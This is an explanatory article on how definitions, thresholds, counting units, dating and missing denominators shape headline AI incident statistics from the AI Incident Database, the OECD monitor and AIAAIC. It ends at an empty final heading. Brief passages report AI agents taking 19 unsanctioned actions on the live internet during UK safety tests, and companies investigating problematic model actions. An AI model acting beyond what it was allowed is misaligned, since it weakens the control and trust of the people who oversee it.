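# How Definitions Shape Headline Statistics on AI Failures and Incidents

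## What a failure statistic is made of

Statistics on AI failures are counts and percentages meant to show how often AI systems cause harm, misbehave, or fall short of their buyers' hopes. Public databases compile them from news reports, AI companies use logs of their own models' behavior, and consultancies and universities survey businesses. Journalists and lawmakers quote the figures, often without the rules used to produce them.

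Three recent totals of AI incidents were compiled under different rules for nearly everything, so the steep rise from one to the next isn't evidence that incidents are increasing. The AI Incident Database, a public archive whose human editors group news reports into incidents, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. A largely automated news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Both numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from "recent months".

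### The choices behind a count

The first choice is what to call the events being counted. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) recalled why the database's makers chose "incident". "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" exclude intentional harm; "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are not events; and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific. "Incident" avoids these problems, but it is broad enough to need a rule about what qualifies, and the main trackers have written different rules.

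The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. A near miss, an event that almost caused harm, therefore counts as a hazard.

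The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't, because the built-in safeguard worked.

In December 2026, the OECD's monitor (*AIM*) listed AI-driven cyberattacks on two Greek ministries as a "hazard". The country's security staff had stopped the attacks before they did any damage. Under the database's guide, the same attacks could count as an incident if harm was credible and something other than a routine safeguard prevented it.

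The next component is the inclusion threshold, the least that must have happened, or that someone must have alleged, for an event to count. Atherton and McGregor require a documented bad consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience. They exclude a chatbot outage, even when thousands of users complain, unless it leads to something worse, such as an interruption of emergency care. The OECD's monitor does have an entry for an outage, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), and the machine-written explanation beneath it treats lost access as a direct harm to users. The threshold for the companies' tens of thousands of cases is far lower than either. In those cases, a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, and most are not known to have hurt anyone.

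Counting an AI failure also requires judging whether AI was to blame. The database's editors apply a but-for test by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. In the OECD's monitor, software writes the reasoning and assigns the label. Neither tracker requires a court ruling. When the Dutch data company Icecat sued OpenAI over its product database, the monitor labelled the lawsuit an incident based on the claim, and Atherton and McGregor say that their database records allegations without ruling on them.

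The unit of counting, or what adds one to the total, can matter more than all of this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, during which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The database attached four news and official reports to the record. The episode, which involved two companies' models, can therefore be counted as one incident, four reports or 19 actions. The database normally adds a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing incident as a report instead of opening a new incident. McGregor's figure of 6,173 in May 2026 was a count of reports, about four for every incident number the database had issued by then.

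Repeated failures are harder to count. If the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way, the database by default groups the new event under the first case as a "variant", though editors may open a separate record when the grouping would hide something important. The field has no agreed practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists two questions as unsolved: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people.

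A year's total depends on which date an editor assigns to each incident. Editors at the AI Incident Database prefer the date of the event to the date of the news. Their roundup for early 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026) included a 2023 video that used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić. Late additions like this one keep changing past years' totals, as Stanford HAI warns in a footnote. A peak month can also look flattering or alarming, depending on who quotes it. When the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435, its six-month average was 326. The companies' figure covers "recent months", with no start date.

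The last component, and the one most often missing, is the denominator. Dividing a count by the number of cases that could have gone wrong, or by exposure, turns it into a rate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Exposure might be conversations, miles driven or medical scans read. In its statement of criteria, the AI Incident Database cites aviation as the model, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of crashes alone would understate that improvement because people now fly much more.

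None of the three headline totals comes with a denominator. Incident 1633 has one, because the 19 actions came from 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. That is about 0.16 actions per run, which does not necessarily mean that 16% of runs went wrong, because a single run can produce several actions. Calculating that percentage would require a count of the runs that went wrong, not of the actions.

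### Definitions and taxonomies

Most of these choices are part of the definition, which determines what gets into a dataset and therefore the total. A taxonomy sorts the entries by kind of harm, cause or severity, so changing it moves entries between categories without changing the total.

Disagreements over definitions are more worrying than disagreements over taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that competing definitions cause friction because a legal definition determines who must report what. Competing taxonomies can coexist, since one may sort incidents by why a system failed and another by who was harmed. The AI Incident Database hosts several. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify the database's reports, applying five taxonomies to the same incidents.

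One organisation may categorise incidents by a distinction that another uses to decide what counts as an incident. An older taxonomy on the AI Incident Database's site has a field for whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. Of 100 incidents classified this way, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The database counts all 100 as incidents. Under a definition that requires actual harm, such as the OECD's, the 15 near misses would drop out and the total would be between 41 and 85, depending on how many of the unclear cases had caused harm.

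### One chatbot, many totals

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations about medicine in a year and gives wrong advice in 1,000 of them. Forty people follow the wrong advice, three of them are injured, and the press covers one of the three cases, in five articles.

The same set of wrong answers from an AI system can produce very different failure counts. A company that logs every wrong answer would count 1,000 failures, someone who counts only the people who acted on the advice would count 40, and a hospital that counts patients would count three. A database built from news reports would record one incident, but an analyst who mistakenly counts articles instead of incidents would report five.

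The published definitions don't neatly pick out one of these numbers. Under the OECD's wording, the three injuries are incidents, if whoever is counting knows about them. The 37 cases in which someone followed the advice and wasn't hurt look like hazards, and the 960 wrong answers that nobody followed do too if "could plausibly lead to" is read generously. Atherton and McGregor would usually leave out those 960, since they consider an incorrect answer that no one relies on to be a product error or at most an "issue", their word for a risk without an event. How they would classify the 37 depends on why no one was hurt. A case is a near harm if a pharmacist refused to fill the prescription, but probably not if the dose was harmless.

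The but-for test can also remove cases. If one of the three injured people had already decided to take the drug before asking the chatbot, an editor might well strike that case, leaving two. Even if all three cases became public, the database could list them as one incident with two variants, because the system, the cause and the harm are the same.

Suppose twice as many people use the chatbot and nothing else changes. The new users resemble the old ones, the software works as well as before, and reporters cover the same share of cases.

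| What adds one to the total | First year | Twice the use |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A person who follows it | 40 | 80 |
| An injured person | 3 | 6 |
| A case in the press | 1 | 2 |
| A news article | 5 | 10 |
| A faulty product | 1 | 1 |
| **Injuries per 100,000 conversations** | **3** | **3** |

Every count of events or articles has doubled, so a headline could truthfully say that chatbot injuries rose 100% in a year, even though the risk in any one conversation hasn't changed. The count of faulty products hasn't changed either, but only because it counts the chatbot once, even if it injures thousands of people.

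The same three injuries can also produce several accurate rates, so a company and its critics could quote different figures and both be right. Three injuries is 0.003% of 100,000 conversations, 0.3% of the 1,000 people who received wrong advice, and 7.5% of the 40 who followed it. The first rate measures the risk of asking the chatbot a medical question, and the last measures the risk of acting on its mistakes.

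### Why a count can rise

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count mixes together how readily people report harm, how much they use the technology, and how often each use does harm. In the simplest form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

For the invented chatbot in its first year, that is 100,000 × 3/100,000 × 1/3, which gives the one case reported in the press. Suppose the database shows two cases the next year. Any of three changes could produce that count. Reporters may have taken more interest and found two of the three injuries, in which case nothing changed for patients. If the press still reported a third of injuries, use may have doubled, with six injuries at the old rate, or an update may have made the chatbot worse, so that the same 100,000 conversations produced six injuries.

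The count can rise while the product improves. If use quadruples and the risk per conversation halves, 400,000 conversations at 1.5 injuries per 100,000 produce six injuries, of which two reach the press. McGregor described self-driving cars this way, as more widely deployed and safer per mile. The count still matters, because six injuries are worse than three even if the rate has fallen. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a falling rate can coexist with large and growing harm. They suggest controlling deployment or access when harm grows mainly because use is growing, and addressing the cause when harm per use is growing.

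What would it take to read a trend from the counts alone? Dividing one year's equation by the previous year's gives

growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in harm per exposure × growth in share recorded

where each "growth" is this year's value divided by last year's. If the share recorded stays the same, its growth is 1 and it drops out. A database that catches only a hundredth of all harm can then still track the growth of total harm correctly, so long as it catches the same hundredth every year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they say that trends hold up better than absolute numbers, as long as the sources of bias are stable and the measuring procedure is fixed. Separating use from risk still takes an outside estimate of exposure, and for most kinds of AI harm the companies that hold the usage data have not published it.

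Reporting has probably not been stable. Atherton and McGregor list language, press freedom, legal access and the capacity of their own editors among the things that determine what their database covers, and any of these can change from one year to the next. The rules can change too, and the guide moved to a second, much longer version on October 1, 2026. Editors might now accept an event they would have rejected in September, or reject one they would have accepted, which would change the yearly total even if AI systems behaved the same.

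## The AI Incident Database's yearly count

The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Most people who quote these numbers got them, directly or indirectly, from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, where they appear in the first highlight. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) had reported the 2024 count as a record and a 56.4% increase, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023.

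Stanford HAI says it relies on this database for its "reliability and stable incident records". Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the series from Stanford HAI as a dataset, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeats both of Stanford HAI's totals and ties the rise to wider deployment. The database records alleged harms, but Stanford HAI omits that qualification when it describes the contents as cases in which AI systems "have caused or nearly caused harm". Our World in Data uses nearly the same words.

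### From a news story to a number

On October 1, 2024, a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. When he came to trial for attempted murder, the Swiss news site 20 Minuten reported that, according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. The database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, lists that article under Incident 1691, with a date of September 16, 2026.

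An entry starts with a public web form. The submitter pastes in an article's link, title, author, publication date and full text, proposes a date for the incident, and marks whether the article describes an incident or an "issue", meaning a risk where no event has occurred.

An editor then decides whether it qualifies. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The stabbing easily meets most of these requirements, but the causal role is debatable. The man might well have attacked the children without a chatbot, which would rule the case out under the but-for test. The editors accepted it, with "reportedly" in the title. Other editors could reasonably have rejected it, and the total would be one lower.

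The editor also searches for an existing record of the same event, because the event would be counted twice if a match were missed. If the editor finds no match, the event gets a new number. The search gets harder as the archive grows, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds the existing incidents most similar to a new report.

An incident's date determines which year's total it counts toward. Editors use the day of the harmful event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, the date of the first harm in an ongoing episode, the first event in a connected series, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, or the article itself. Under these rules, the stabbing is dated October 2024, so an article that reached the database in September 2026 adds one to the 2024 total. It arrived five months after Stanford HAI published the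 55% rise, which uses 2024 as its base year.

### What the definition covers

The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm can be to people, property or the environment.

"Alleged" means that an incident can enter the database without proof. The 2025 entries include the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI rejects the claim that the chatbot encouraged him, but the case remains in the database, as the news site TechRound noted. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the short form of the definition. A blog version by McGregor and colleagues explains that most classification decisions depend on whether someone alleges that a case meets the stricter criteria.

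"Near harm" includes cases where luck or an outsider prevented the damage. Incident 8, for example, covers Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. A voice-cloning scam also qualifies if a bank employee stops the victim's transfer in time.

The requirement that an incident be an "event" excludes many reports. McGregor and colleagues list three news stories that failed this test: one about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet wronged anyone, a general warning about deepfakes in online dating, and one about altered street signs that could fool machine vision. They had also received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, and held them back until someone documented the misidentification of a Palestinian. They acknowledged that the system's existence could itself count as a harm to privacy. Even then, the case might not qualify, because the people running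 the checkpoints might cause the same harms without the software.

"Implicated" is the broadest word because it includes cases where the AI didn't malfunction. Two entries from September 2026 concern police officers, one in Kansas and one in California, who used automated license-plate readers to track partners and rivals. The cameras presumably worked as intended, as the software does in most deepfake scams.

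The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020; published in conference proceedings in 2021), had a narrower emphasis. It described a collection of incidents in which intelligent systems "have caused safety, fairness, or other real world problems", and its abstract equates incidents with failures of intelligent systems. By late 2022, the definition used "implicated" instead of "caused" and also included the word "alleged".

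The editors probably never read the word "failures" strictly enough to exclude a criminal who clones a voice with a tool that works perfectly, since by McGregor's account they chose the word "incident" partly to cover intentional harm. The detailed rules may have changed more over time. *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes "adaptive criteria" and a "growing rule set" rather than a fixed boundary. Atherton and McGregor apply the current rules to new and actively revised entries, and want any broad cleanup of old ones to be a planned project. The totals for 2021 and 2025 therefore reflect partly different rules.

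### Repeated events and campaigns

The checkpoints raised a second problem, which was how to count incidents if facial recognition misidentifies people every day and someone reports every case. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" because they feared that many near-identical entries would overwhelm the editors.

A variant has to involve the same system as the first case, so Atherton and McGregor usually advise against the label when nobody knows which system was involved. This probably gives scams a larger share of the count. Victims of a fake voice or video rarely learn which tool produced it, so two almost identical scams can become two incidents, while two similar failures of one named chatbot may become one incident and a variant. Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown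 developer.

A coordinated campaign with the same actors, tools and targets can count as a single incident. Part of the campaign can also have its own record if something such as a separate victim, date or consequence makes it useful to look up, so one campaign can add two or more incidents to the total. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Russian disinformation about Ukraine. The database has one entry for the long-running use of AI to erode Western support and another for a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the president's wife.

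Grouping can also make a very large harm add very little to the statistics. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. The scandal brought down the government. The database counts it as one incident, number 101, although Paeth and colleagues recognise the case for treating each family's harm as a separate incident.

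Generative AI makes the problem worse. In January 2026, Booth cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. By the end of that month, the database had reached only Incident 1361 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Editors may not open a record for every image in a campaign, which is sensible, since otherwise records about one chatbot would far outnumber all the others. But it means the yearly total is a poor guide to how many people AI harmed.

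### A total that keeps moving

In early 2026, the research and news outlet Cybernews reviewed the database's entries for 2025 and counted 346. Stanford HAI published a figure of 362 in April. Late entries probably explain most of the difference, though Cybernews may also have counted slightly differently. The increase from 233 in 2024 is 48% using Cybernews's count and 55% using Stanford HAI's.

The database's editors regularly add incidents long after they happened. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found 874 incidents in a copy of the database downloaded on January 13, 2025. About a year later, the numbering had reached 1361, an increase of 487, but Stanford HAI counted only 362 incidents dated 2025. Gaps in the numbering and incidents from January 2026 account for some of the difference, and older incidents account for much of the rest. Atherton (2025), in *AI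 Incident Roundup*, reported adding almost a hundred incidents in February and March 2025, including some that the editors had missed earlier.

The Kansas police case shows how long this can take. A local television station reported the officer's arrest on October 31, 2022, and the database lists the story with a date of September 16, 2026. The California case, which involved the same brand of license-plate reader, appeared within days of the Kansas case. The editors may have been looking for such cases at the time. If so, they added an incident to a total nearly four years old because of a current interest.

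The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a chart of "reporting lag", the time from an incident to its first news report. The Kansas case would have a short lag by this measure, because the delay came after the news report.

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition gives the same count for 2024 as its 2025 edition did, 233, even though the database's editors had added older events in between and Stanford HAI has a footnote about revisions. It seems to have compared two early counts, each taken a few months after the year ended. That is defensible, because the editors had a similar amount of time to add incidents for each year. Taking both counts from the live database on the same day would give 2024 an extra year of late entries and make the growth look smaller.

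Early counts are comparable only if the editors worked equally fast in both years, and their pace varies. They issued 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's roundup for those months, 108 from November to January, and 336 from February to September 19, 2026. The monthly average rose from about 34 in the first period to about 44 in the last. The increase could reflect more harm, more news coverage or more editing, and the counts alone are not enough to separate these causes.

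The live total for 2025 has probably passed 362 by now, but by how much is unclear, because the latest incident number does not reveal which years the new entries belong to. Suppose that a tenth of those 336 entries, or 34, concerned 2025 and that none of them were in Stanford HAI's count. The effect on growth would depend on what happened to 2024:

| Basis | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
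| Cybernews's count for 2025 | 233 | 346 | 48% |
| Stanford HAI's figures | 233 | 362 | 55% |
| Invented case: 34 late entries for 2025 only | 233 | 396 | 70% |
| Invented case: 34 late entries for each year | 267 | 396 | 48% |

The count rises strongly in every row. The precision of "55%" is what doesn't hold up.

### How much of the rise is deepfakes?

Of the 346 incidents that Cybernews examined, 179 (52%) involved deepfakes, meaning fake audio, video or images. Fraud accounted for 132 cases, 107 of which used deepfakes. Another 37 cases involved violent or unsafe content. In one case, a British widow lost £500,000 to scammers who used AI to impersonate the actor Jason Momoa.

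Without deepfakes, the 2025 count falls to 167. The growth rate of the remaining incidents can't be calculated because no 2024 count sorted by the same rules is available. The closest figures are from The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), which found 190 deepfake incidents in the database from 2014 to mid-2025 and reported that they made up almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023. Cybernews found nearly as many in 2025 alone. Either deepfakes surged in the second half of that year or, as seems likely, Cybernews used a broader definition.

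The two shares still give a rough range for the growth in other incidents. If a third of the 233 incidents in 2024 were deepfakes, about 155 were not, and other incidents rose only 8%, to 167. If the share was already 52%, about 112 were not, and other incidents rose 48%, the same as the total. If 66 of the 2024 incidents were deepfakes, the number of other incidents did not change.

The 8% is probably too low because it combines a narrow definition of deepfakes for 2024 with what looks like a broad one for 2025, which exaggerates the growth in deepfakes and understates growth in other incidents. The 48% is probably too high because it is calculated as if deepfakes' share of incidents had not grown. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that, in the same database, incidents involving systems that generate video, voice or images have risen dramatically since 2022 and now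 make up around half of the total.

Deepfake cases are serious, but a rise in the count that comes mostly from impersonation is evidence about criminals using cheap tools. It is only weak evidence that chatbots, cars or hiring software are failing more often.

### Whose harms reach the database

An event can enter the count only if someone publishes a report of it and someone else submits it. Editors Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. They expect the database to miss harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration. The use of an algorithm to deny people a benefit, for example, is much less likely to make the news than a fake video of a politician.

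African countries supply about 4.2% of the database's records, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, an article on the database's site. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, though lower use of AI probably explains part of the gap. The African share in the OECD's automated monitor was even lower, at about 1.3%, so automation doesn't obviously solve the problem. The AI Incident Database's editors search African news sources and fact-checking services, which may be why its African share is higher.

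The supply of reports also depends on very few people. For *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database in March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The top submitters were current or former editors. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, described AI incident databases in general as reliant on volunteers and inconsistent donations. The yearly count could therefore change if one editor starts a new project or takes a long break.

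These biases have probably changed over time, so they affect the growth rate as well as the total. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The size of that effect is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the 55% increase reflects more harm, even before adjusting for growth in AI use.

Atherton's answer to the problem of missing cases is that "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them". Paeth and colleagues develop the argument further, saying that some facts about an incident will always be missing, even where the law requires reporting, because companies lose logs and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the AI. They point out that people in aviation and cybersecurity report incidents despite the same problem.

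The archive is worth keeping even if it is incomplete. McGregor's founding paper gives the example of a social network about to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer searches the database and finds the case of a man who was arrested after his post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The officer learns to label machine translations clearly, and that lesson is useful whether or not the database caught every other bad translation that year. But gaps do matter for the growth rate, because it depends on how much the database missed in each year. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against treating the archive as a complete census.

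Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news stories usually contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap with official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of incidents added since that effort began have one. Richards and colleagues found the database more useful for studying what happens after a failure. For example, deepfake incidents with no known developer or deployer seemed to prompt the strongest demands for new laws, while many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses.

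## The OECD's monthly count of incidents and hazards

The OECD's monitor recorded 435 AI incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The gap probably comes mostly from how the monitor works. Its software scans far more news than the database's volunteers can, sometimes turns one event into several entries, and includes stories about trends as well as events. A looser definition isn't the obvious explanation, because the OECD's definition excludes near misses, which the database's editors accept.

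### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Perset and Aranda sort events by whether the harm has happened and how bad it is.

| Severity | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed harm | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Serious harm | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Harm that disrupts a whole community or society | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

The four kinds of harm are interpreted broadly. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and critical infrastructure includes elections and the financial system in some countries. Violations of rights include breaches of labour and intellectual property law, hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation. Harm to property, communities or the environment includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation.

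A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms, though disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what "serious" means and allow small incidents to add up to a serious one.

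The definition of an incident covers the development and use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, so misuse of a system that works perfectly can count. An incident can also occur before release, for example if a company infringes copyright by training a model on protected work. The words "directly or indirectly leads to" also allow other people's decisions to come between the system and the harm. In San Jose, for example, a police officer used an AI license-plate reader to find a domestic violence victim and told his cousin, her alleged abuser, where she was. Perset and Aranda set no limit on how many decisions can intervene and offer no equivalent of the AI Incident Database's but-for test.

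The phrase that defines a hazard, "could plausibly lead to", is looser still. It sets no minimum probability, and it covers general risks as well as near misses. In September 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included Meta's launch of Muse, an AI agent that can book flights and make purchases, and a letter in which 25 Fields Medal winners warned about AI's effect on mathematics. By December, the monitor had added Elon Musk's goal of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 and a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, about human extinction. The number of hazards listed therefore depends partly on how often prominent people warn about AI.

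### How the software builds an entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the process as of September 2025. The process starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". Each day, the monitor retrieves the roughly 1,000 events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.

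Two OpenAI models then sort these events using Event Registry's summaries. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

The models next classify each article from its full text, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o first labels an event an incident but then labels two of its three articles hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the event is excluded. This protects against a misleading summary, but a few speculative follow-up articles could cause an event that involved real harm to be labelled a hazard.

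A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different, highly ranked outlets. Finally, to find duplicates, the software turns the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar numbers, and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belong with the new one. If none do, the software adds a new entry to the monitor. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

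One entry from December 2026 shows how the labelling can go wrong. A scammer in Miaoli, Taiwan, sent AI-generated photographs to an 81-year-old man and asked him for money for supposed funeral expenses. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fakes, and the man lost nothing. The OECD's monitor nevertheless labels the case an incident. The machine-written explanation cites "the direct role of AI in the scam attempt", although it also describes the harm as "narrowly averted".

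That contradicts the OECD's own definitions, under which near misses are hazards. In the same month, the monitor listed the foiled cyberattacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard. An editor who saw both cases would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

### One event, several entries

The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and it adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published after that are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The search for duplicates should catch some of them, but a summary of a court ruling may not closely resemble a summary of the accident that led to it.

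Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist on March 1. The first articles form one entry. The cyclist sues on March 20, a regulator opens an investigation in June, and a court rules the following year. If the software doesn't connect the coverage of these events, the monitor will show four incidents in three different months. The AI Incident Database would normally count the injury once. Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day window has a real effect on the monitor's counts, because coverage of an incident often continues for months or years.

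Old harms can also enter the monitor as new incidents. In September 2026, Iowa announced how it would spend $126 million from a settlement with Meta, whose platforms had allegedly damaged children's mental health. The OECD's monitor lists this as an incident dated September 14, although the alleged harm came earlier.

The monitor's search for duplicates can miss even easy cases, where the articles come out together. The monitor has two entries dated December 4, 2026 for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, and two dated September 12 for the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. All four entries are classed as hazards, so they don't inflate the number of incidents.

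The monitor also contains composite narratives, which are entries based on a trend story, warning or statistic instead of one event. One incident from December 2026 covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Another covers a rise in AI-written phishing emails in Hungary. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases of self-harm, they found many more duplicates and composite narratives in the monitor.

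Among the 17 entries at the top of the OECD's monitor on December 5, 2026, 11 were hazards and six were incidents. Of those six, two were the stories about Brazil and Hungary, a third concerned new Chinese rules on insider trading, and a fourth was the foiled scam in Taiwan. Only the other two were specific events in which the harm had happened. A South Korean student cheated in exams with AI, and a Vietnamese fabric seller used ChatGPT to copy a designer's work. Six incidents are far too few to correct the January figure, but the 435 incidents it counts are not 435 separate accidents.

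### What the 435 includes

The January count of 435 almost certainly excludes hazards. Stanford HAI calls the entries "incidents" without saying whether hazards are included, but its link to the data opens the monitor with a filter set to "AI incident". Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor by mid-2026, so hazards made up 37% of all entries. If January had the same mix, incidents and hazards together would have totaled about 690.

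The monitor's home page gives only a combined total of incidents and hazards, which doesn't show whether incidents have become more or less frequent since January. The total rose from 17,629 on September 14, 2026 to 19,660 on December 5, or about 25 entries a day. If 63% of those entries were incidents, as in the monitor as a whole by mid-2026, there were about 16 incidents a day, but if only half were, there were about 12. January's peak of 435 incidents, or 14 a day, falls between the two.

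The OECD's own description is also confusing. It gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 300 and 900 a month. The two figures may date from different periods.

The OECD has also changed its method at least once. Before November 2024, it classified news with older machine-learning techniques instead of language models. It then began relabelling the earlier entries with the new method, and in September 2025 it said that work was still under way. Stanford HAI's chart runs from 2020 to January 2026, so it includes months before and after the change. If the relabelling was unfinished when Stanford HAI took the data, the switch could account for some of the apparent growth between 2024 and 2025. It can't explain why January 2026 was so far above the six-month average of 326, because all of those months came after the switch.

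The OECD seems to have made a second change. By September 2026, the explanations beneath entries mentioned two categories missing from the 2025 description, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". Complementary information appears to mean updates on earlier events, so the new category should lower the count by removing some follow-up stories. It is unclear when the OECD introduced this category, and it may have been during the six months used to calculate the figure of 326.

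The OECD partly accounts for growing news coverage by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reported that incidents were rising in absolute terms but stable as a share of those events. According to the monitor's home page, however, the share has fallen.

That makes the rise look less alarming, but it isn't evidence that AI has become safer. The share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits while the same number of people got hurt. A stable share also wouldn't show that the rise comes only from more news coverage, since wider use of AI probably produces both more news and more harm.

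### What three databases would do with a foiled scam

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), uses another definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The word "sudden" excludes harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking.

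Li and colleagues drew 499 generative AI incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and because they considered its definition of an incident broader. They wanted single events, and the OECD's definition also accepts a "circumstance" or a "series of events". It is narrower in another way, because it requires actual harm.

The scam in Taiwan, in which nobody lost money, shows how the three definitions differ. Atherton and McGregor give a very similar case as an example of near harm, so the AI Incident Database could accept it. An editor might still object that the AI may fail the but-for test, because romance scammers managed for years with stolen photographs of real people. Under the OECD's definitions the scam is a hazard, though the monitor's software classified it as an incident. It probably doesn't meet AIAAIC's definition,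 because there was no loss and an attempted fraud against one man isn't a crisis, but an editor could interpret "disruption" broadly enough to include it.

Two other entries from the monitor divide the databases differently:

| Event | AI Incident Database's rules | OECD's definitions | OECD monitor's label | AIAAIC's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled scam in Taiwan | Incident, if AI passes the but-for test | Hazard | Incident | Probably excluded |
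| Launch of Meta's Muse | At most an "issue" | Hazard | Hazard | Excluded |
| AI fraud across Brazil | Usually excluded, as no specific event | Incident, as a series of events | Incident | Excluded, as not sudden |

### Breadth or editing?

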